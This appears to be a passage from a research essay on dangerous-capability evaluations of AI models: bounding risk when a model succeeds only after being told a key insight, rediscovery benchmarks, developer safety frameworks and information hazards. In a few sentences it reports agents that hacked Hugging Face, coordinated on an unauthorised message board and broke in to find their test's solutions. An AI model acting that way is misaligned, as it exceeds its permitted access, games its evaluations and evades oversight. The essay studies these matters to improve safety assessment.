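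Engineers found the same problem in nuclear safety long before anyone raised it about AI. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who believes that a system's failure rate is below y but sees a probability x that this belief is wrong. In the worst case, the expert should expect a failure with probability x + y − xy, which is the same formula with x in place of u. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and few experts could justify that much confidence.

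The bound for repeated attempts depends on whether u is a frequency or a doubt. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of taking an untested route, the danger grows with each attempt, and the bound for ten independent attempts is about 56%. If u is instead a 5% doubt about whether the model has an easier route at all, it counts only once, and the bound for ten attempts is about 30%. A developer that publishes a value for u should say which it means.

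Allowing for certain success on untested routes is very pessimistic, and evaluators may be able to do better. Strigini (2025), in a talk on safety claims, gives the example of being 90% sure that a failure rate is one in ten million, with a 10% chance that it is really one in a hundred. The overall rate is then about one in a thousand, ten thousand times worse than the original claim. Strigini recommends a "backup claim", a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. In this case, the backup could be a limit r on how often the model would succeed on an untested route:

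P(success) ≤ ur + (1 − u)q

If r is 10%, the bound falls from 7.9% to about 3.4%. Evaluators could support a value for r by telling the model many insights from the same field and measuring how often it can use them successfully. This evidence helps only to the extent that the unknown insight is about as hard to use as the known ones.

### Whether anyone can estimate u

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose evaluators run a model 200 times and sort the runs by the approach it took. If ten approaches appear exactly once, the chance that the next run takes an approach not yet seen is about 10 in 200, or 5%. When many approaches have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet.

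Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use it to estimate how likely a software user is to meet a defect that testing missed. Their estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29% and the average true probability was 28%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. They also cite a proof that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share without assumptions about how common the rare cases are.

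The estimate is valid only for attempts like those in the sample. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that an error remains undiscovered "in the fuzzer's search space", which excludes errors the fuzzer could never trigger.

For an AI model, this means evaluators can estimate how often it takes unfamiliar approaches under test conditions. They could then test each approach they find, so u covers only the ones still unseen. They would have to understand the transcripts well enough to tell whether two runs took the same approach, which gets harder as the ideas get stranger. An attacker might also push the model towards approaches it would rarely choose on its own.

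A low estimate isn't very reassuring when there are many users, either. If u is 0.1%, 100,000 attempts will include about 100 on untested routes.

Past tests give a rough check on whether 5% is plausible. On the freon task studied by Højmark and colleagues, the gap between the milestone estimate and the measured rate suggests that around a third of all attempts succeeded by a route the designers left out. The designers weren't trying to list every route, and the task was easy, so this doesn't give a value of u for a careful test of a dangerous capability. It does suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume u is small just because they can't think of another route.

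Experience after release can quickly reduce some kinds of doubt. In one example, Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than 0.05% of the time. With no operating record, the worst-case failure probability is about 1.05%. After 50 uses without a failure, it drops below 0.06%, because a system much worse than the expert believed would probably have failed by then.

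Months of use without an attack are much weaker evidence about an undiscovered insight. The calculation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. The 50 uses are informative because a bad system could have failed in any of them, but a model can't carry out an attack that depends on an idea until it or somebody else thinks of it. Once the idea is public, every attacker can start from it, and the earlier record no longer applies.

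Evaluators can therefore estimate the part of u that comes from a model's known habits, but not the part that comes from ideas nobody has had. Any number for the second part is an expert's judgement with no track record to support it. A developer can still show how much its conclusion depends on that judgement, for instance by publishing the bound for several values of u. DeepMind did not quantify the doubts it had raised about its own safety case for Gemini, and its external reviewers argued that a developer can't treat such doubts as accepted risks in a safety case without explaining why they are acceptable.

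### Why the bound does not carry over to the next model

Even a valid bound applies only to the model that evaluators tested. A successor may use the same insight much more reliably, which raises q, and may find it without help. It may also find ideas that the tested model never could, which raises u.

A model's failure with help can be weak evidence about what a larger model can do. In one series of models tested by van Adrichem and colleagues, those trained with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations scored at most 12% on school mathematics problems, even when given the full worked solution without the final answer. The largest model, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9% with no help. An evaluator who saw only the smaller models' results might have thought the ability was far off, when a model with somewhat more than ten times the training could already do better without help.

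But hinted scores can help predict such a change. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured how the success of models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations rose with the amount of help, and used the pattern to forecast the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The forecast was within three percentage points, while a forecast from unaided scores alone was 13 points too low. However, the help was more than a written hint, because a stronger model that could see the solution helped choose each word. The method also needs some successes, so it can't produce a forecast from a model that fails at every level of help.

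The bound can also become outdated as developers improve their models. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case point out that awareness of its own situation, and some of the skills behind stealth, make a model more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to improve the abilities that its safety case relied on being absent. They recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For an insight-supplied test, one such behaviour would be a new model completing more of the task with the same hint, even if it still fails.

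## What risk remains when a model succeeds once told

When a model fails a dangerous task unaided but succeeds once evaluators tell it the key insight, it already has the other skills the task requires. The model is safe on that task only as long as it doesn't find the insight itself and nobody tells it.

The remaining risk depends on who already has the insight. If the evaluators supplied a published one, such as the idea behind an old software flaw, any user could paste the same text into a prompt, so the relevant score is the one with the insight. If they supplied a secret one, perhaps a flaw they have found but not yet reported, safety depends on keeping it secret. If they are worried about an insight nobody has had yet, success with older insights from the same field suggests that the model could use the new one too.

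### How the insight can arrive

A model may find the insight itself, a user may supply it, or somebody may publish it.

A user who supplies the insight needs imagination but not much technical skill, because the model does the technical work. If a program can check the results, the user doesn't need to know which idea is right, and someone with 200 half-formed ideas can have the model try them all. The ideas could also come from a different AI model. A developer that measures only how often its own model finds the insight will therefore underestimate the risk.

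Once a key insight is published, any model with web search can use it that day, and later models will learn it in training. A model that passed its tests could therefore become dangerous later even if its developer changes nothing. Defenders also learn about the insight, which helps a lot if they can fix the vulnerable software but much less if the insight is a new way to make a weapon.

Several modest chances can add up to a large one. Suppose that over a year there is a 30% chance that the model finds the insight, a 10% chance that a user supplies it, and a 6% chance that somebody publishes it, which is close to RAND's estimate of how often others find and disclose a secret software flaw. If these events are independent, the chance that the insight arrives is

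1 − (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.94) = 41%

### Many attempts, and attempts that share results

If a model finds the insight in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that it finds it at least once in 1,200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. A large developer's users could make that many attempts in a day.

Sharing the insight between attempts matters most when execution is also difficult. Suppose a model finds the insight once in 1,000 attempts and, once it has the insight, completes the task once in 100. If 1,500 attempts run separately, the chance that any of them completes the task is about 1.5%. If the first 1,200 only look for the insight and pass it on to the other 300, the chance rises to about 66%. That is a best case for the attacker, because a person or program has to recognise the right idea among 1,200 transcripts.

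Pooling helps even more when a task needs several small ideas. Suppose it needs four, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one of 40 separate attempts will find all four is about 0.4%. If the attempts share what they find, the chance that they will collectively find all four rises to about 94%.

Agents have already shared work during an attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI (2026) concluded from the incident that advanced models can discover and exploit new attack paths in real systems without seeing the source code.

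The figure of 70% depends on the attempts being independent, and attempts by copies of one model given the same instructions may not be. Suppose only one wording in a hundred can lead the model to the idea, and such a wording does so one time in ten. The average discovery rate is still 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who makes 1,200 attempts with a single randomly chosen wording has only about a 1% chance of seeing the idea, while there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 users who each choose their own wording will get it. Evaluators should therefore vary the instructions as well as repeat them.

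### Estimating the discovery rate

If evaluators hold a secret insight, they can run the model unaided on the task and count how often it finds that insight. When the dangerous insight is unknown, they can instead use a held-out rediscovery test like InnovationEval, in which the model has to find a known insight that was absent from its training data.

The idea is older than AI models. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory wanted to know how easily nuclear weapons might spread.

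Evaluators first have to find an insight that is newer than the model's training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tests built from biomedical studies, uses only papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it tested. Publication dates can mislead because a journal article may have appeared online as a preprint months earlier. *BioStudyBench* therefore checked when each paper first appeared, and discarded 95 candidates as a result.

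Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is an easy but unreliable way to test it on an old discovery, because models still use later knowledge when it bears on the question, as *BioStudyBench* notes from earlier research. Web search with a date filter can also leak newer information, since a page with an old date may have been updated. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) grades such leaks from 0, for nothing relevant, to 4, for a page that gives away the answer. The cleanest arrangement is to give the model a fixed collection of older documents and no internet access.

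Evaluators may not know exactly what a developer trained its model on. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) can show that the published conclusions never entered the model's workspace, but it can't show that the model never saw related papers in training. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) looks for one visible sign of leakage, the use of a name that was first released after the cutoff and that the model could not have invented independently. This check should produce few false alarms, but it misses a model that remembers the idea without its name.

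Another check compares results on papers from before and after the training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026), which used only 30 papers, found that every model it tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later ones, as one would expect if memory had helped with the earlier ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared tasks of similar difficulty and found no consistent advantage for the earlier papers. Its comparison is fairer because it accounts for difficulty, but its groups were small, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

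### Scoring partial rediscovery

A model may find part of an insight, and a score that records this gives evaluators more to work with than a zero. *FIRE-Bench* compares an agent's conclusions with the original paper's, claim by claim. Its F₁ score combines the share of the agent's claims that are right with the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

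If an agent makes ten claims and four of them match the five claims in the paper, its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F₁ score is 53%. F₁ penalises an agent for listing every possibility in the hope that one is right. This penalty can be wrong for a dangerous insight, because an attacker who can check results easily doesn't mind the six wrong claims.

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier papers that a discovery built on and had them propose its insight, using 17,000 examples from eight fields. A language model rated how similar each proposal was to the real insight, and its ratings correlated with those of human experts. The researchers then trained a small model to get higher ratings. A separate model that predicts citations ranked the trained model's ideas above those of the same model without this training in 68% of comparisons. Fine-tuning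 may therefore raise a model's discovery rate, and evaluators who test without it may underestimate what a determined user could get.

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results. They gave seven models the titles and abstracts of a paper's references, leaving out everything published on or after the paper's date, and asked for five guesses at what the paper proposed. Another model judged whether each guess matched. Across 643 papers, the models' match rates in the six fields ranged from 3.4% to 15.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, at 13.3%.

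Chen and colleagues also had the four strongest models review one another's guesses and pick the best five of 20 in a tournament. The average match rate rose to 36.0%, and was 31.1% on the 236 papers newer than every model's training data. The models chose without seeing the answers, so attackers might also be able to narrow down a list of ideas without testing each one, which makes the best case for shared attempts less far-fetched. Chen and colleagues caution that the gain may come from having more guesses to choose from as well as from the review.

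These rates are too high to use as discovery rates for a hard insight. A paper's reference list is a hint, because the people who chose it already had the idea. Someone looking for a new kind of attack has no such list and has to choose from the whole literature. The judges were also inconsistent, as the Claude and GPT models accepted more matches than the other two.

### Models trained on old text

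Evaluators could get around the shortage of recent insights by using a model trained only on text from before a historical date. They could test it on more than a century of later discoveries, including some that took people decades to make.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is still difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks its model, TypewriterLM, against 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures how probable a description of each event is under the model, and another asks the model about the event directly. The probability should fall for events after the cutoff, and it does for this model and similar ones. But a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the training data contains no later text, since the model could have learned the answer from a modern history book included by mistake.

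Such a model would be a poor guide to how often a current model would make discoveries, because far less text survives from before 1913 and almost none of it is about computers. The test is better suited to comparing insights. If a series of historical models made some discoveries much more often than others, researchers could study what made those easier.

### Predicting discovery from the training data

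Another approach is to examine the training data instead of testing the model on particular insights. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They use the Good–Turing method, which estimates what a sample has missed, and define a monofact as a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. If a tenth of the training documents each contain a fact found nowhere else, the monofact rate is 10%.

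They divide the statements that a model has not seen into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast number of arbitrary falsehoods. Discoveries come from the frontier. If each candidate there has at most a probability β of being true, then, with high probability,

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. If β is 50%, the monofact rate is 10% and errors are negligible, discoveries can make up at most 5% of what the model writes.

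The theory also predicts the ratio of true ideas to false ones. If a frontier candidate is true with probability γ on average, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood from the frontier. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 1/2, but only one per 999 falsehoods at γ = 1/1,000, where only someone who can check results easily would benefit.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models on data with different monofact rates and asking them for chemical formulas or DNA changes published after the models' cutoffs. Only exact matches counted. Higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries in both model families they tried. This is good evidence for the theory when discoveries are like these, single items similar to many known ones. The theory applies less naturally to a new class of cyberattack. Its bound also covers all discoveries together,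 so it can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to make a particular dangerous discovery.

### Known insights may be the easier ones

Every held-out test uses an insight that somebody has already found, and the undiscovered ones may be harder. Suppose a field starts the year with equal numbers of undiscovered easy and hard ideas, and by December people have found half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Easy ideas will make up about 91% of the year's discoveries but only about a third of the ideas still undiscovered. A test built from that year's papers will then overestimate how often a model finds the remaining ideas.

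For safety, it's better to overestimate the discovery rate than to underestimate it. But tests built from human discoveries can also underestimate it, because they would rarely include ideas that are hard for people but easy for a model. People may have missed such an idea because it combines two fields that few of them know, which is a much smaller obstacle for a model trained on both.

The number of insights in a test also matters more than the number of runs. Suppose evaluators run a model 50 times on each of 20 insights and it finds none of them. After those 1,000 failures, the model's average discovery rate for the 20 insights is probably below 0.3% per run. But because the test covered only 20 insights, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar insights the model could find within 50 runs is about 14%.

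### What a developer can do about it

If a model succeeds once it is told the key insight, its developer can act as if the insight were already available, keep a safety margin, or rely on the insight staying rare.

A developer can act as if the insight were available by choosing safeguards that fit the model's score with the insight. OpenAI has done something similar with whole levels of capability. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. This approach protects against all the ways an insight can arrive, but it's expensive and may keep useful abilities from defenders, and a developer that used it for every imaginable idea might never release anything.

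Karnofsky's standard is that protections should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely the insight is to arrive. If the insight has a 5% chance of arriving within a year, and an attacker with it would have a 60% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $300 million. With a 41% chance of arrival, it is about $2.5 billion. Testers can measure the success rate with the insight fairly well, but the chance of arrival is mostly a guess.

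A safety margin means adding protections before a model reaches the dangerous level, and it usually relies on gradual progress. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that in October 2024 the company admitted its tests in one area had not been designed for the margin its policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up. The company could not make such predictions confidently, but it thought the risk small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. If a user types in the missing idea, however, the model can reach the dangerous level without having improved, however wide the margin.

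Evaluators could instead measure the margin by how much help a model needs to succeed. A developer might require that a model still fail when told the insight, or even when given both the insight and a plan. This gives the developer time to prepare if each new model needs less help than the last, as happened with OpenAI's simulated online shop.

Relying on rarity is the easiest option and the weakest. It can work for a while if the discovery rate is low and few people have access. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 attempts, cutting the number of attempts from 1,200 to 50 reduces the chance of at least one discovery from 70% to about 5%. But rarity provides no protection from a user who already has the idea, and it stops working permanently once somebody publishes the idea.

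### Current frameworks and novel strategies

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. These frameworks differ on whether a model must come up with the key insight itself for the safeguards to apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels, High for capabilities that make existing dangers worse and Critical for those that create dangers with no ready precedent. OpenAI considers novel cyber operations generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by devising and executing novel strategies against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. A model that has to be told the strategy before executing it would not meet that condition, but it might still count as High, which requires safeguards before release.

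In biology, by contrast, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the expert may well supply the key insight. A model that cannot find the insight alone could therefore still reach Critical in biology, even if that weakness keeps it below Critical in the other field.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels by the harm that could follow. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, regardless of who has the idea. But Google derives these levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to harm, so they may not cover an insight that nobody foresees. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model is below all the levels. It also sets alert thresholds, which should show when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.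 These thresholds will work better for gradual progress than for an idea that arrives between two assessments.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such specialists contribute both ideas and skill. A model that supplied only the skill to a team that already had the idea could plausibly cross the threshold, but the policy doesn't discuss that case.

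| Threshold | Could a model that must be told the insight reach it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Not by the route that requires novel strategies |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Yes, if an expert brings the idea |
| Google, critical level, cybersecurity | Yes, if it adds enough expected harm |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Probably, if it replaces a specialist's skill |

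OpenAI has been more cautious than its cybersecurity definition requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule it out, even without direct evidence. The company did this in August 2026 with the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Because it could not rule out the Critical level, it tightened security, monitored the model in all its uses as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Success with a supplied insight would reasonably justify the same decision, since the only remaining step, finding the insight, depends on chance and is outside the developer's control.

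### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Karnofsky proposes a way to decide when to stop relying on reassuring tests. He pairs each tripwire, a capability that would require costly protections, with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. If the tripwire is the ability to guide a non-expert through making a catastrophic weapon, the limit evaluation might require the model to guide a non-expert through an equally difficult but harmless task.

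A model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But no practical test would remain to show this, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Developers can also use tests that are easier to run and measure abilities the limit evaluation requires. Failing one is evidence that the model would fail the limit evaluation.

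Some of Karnofsky's limit evaluations already let people supply insights. To test whether AI greatly speeds up the discovery of software flaws, he suggests giving a model to vulnerability researchers and measuring how many more flaws they find. The researchers would bring their own ideas, so the test would measure what they and the model achieve together. A model that is weak only at finding ideas could do very well in this test but badly when working alone.

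This suggests a stricter rule for capabilities that depend on one insight. If a model passes the limit evaluation only when told the idea, the developer could treat the tripwire as crossed unless it has good reason to think the idea won't become available before the next test. The rule works only if evaluators have an insight to supply. If they don't, the best they can do is bring in people who are likely to have new ones.

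### The danger of writing the insight down

Someone has to put the idea into words to run an insight-supplied test, and writing down a truly dangerous idea is itself a risk. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the risks of spreading true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. He noted that a general idea can be hazardous without any details, and that drawing attention to a topic can also be hazardous. Both points apply here, because an insight is by definition short and the model can supply the details.

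Once an insight is written down, it can leak through prompts, logs and transcripts, any of which a developer might accidentally include in later training data. The model under test might also go looking for it, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did for the solutions to their test. If a test's answer file contained a secret and dangerous idea, a similar break-in would give it to the model and perhaps to others.

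Sharing a test between organisations multiplies the risk of a leak. If each use has a 1% chance of leaking the insight, and ten developers each use the test four times a year, the chance of a leak in a year is about 33%. Publishing only the result is safer, but readers still learn that there is an idea that would let a model do something catastrophic. As the Jacobian conjecture showed, knowing that an answer exists can be a large part of finding it.

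Evaluators can avoid most of this with harmless stand-ins. Karnofsky suggests biological tests that use a pathogen that doesn't spread between people but poses similar laboratory problems. A stand-in for a dangerous insight could be a repaired software flaw, an invented puzzle like Irregular's, or a method from machine-learning research. Evaluators can publish these tests and repeat them on every new model, but a published test soon loses its value for measuring discovery because later models will have been trained on the answer.

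A stand-in task has to leave as much work after the insight as the dangerous task does. Otherwise the test will overstate the model's capability if the stand-in is easier, or understate it if the stand-in is harder. Checking the match properly would require experts to compare the stand-in with the real task, which brings back some of the hazard it was meant to avoid. A small group could make the comparison under strict security and release only the harmless stand-in.

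Evaluators who find a dangerous software flaw can often reduce the risk by reporting it, waiting for the repair, and then testing models on a copy of the old version. By then the insight is much less dangerous, although some systems will remain unrepaired and the same idea may work elsewhere. Nobody can repair the human body in the same way, so evaluators have the strongest reason never to write down secret insights when they concern biological weapons.
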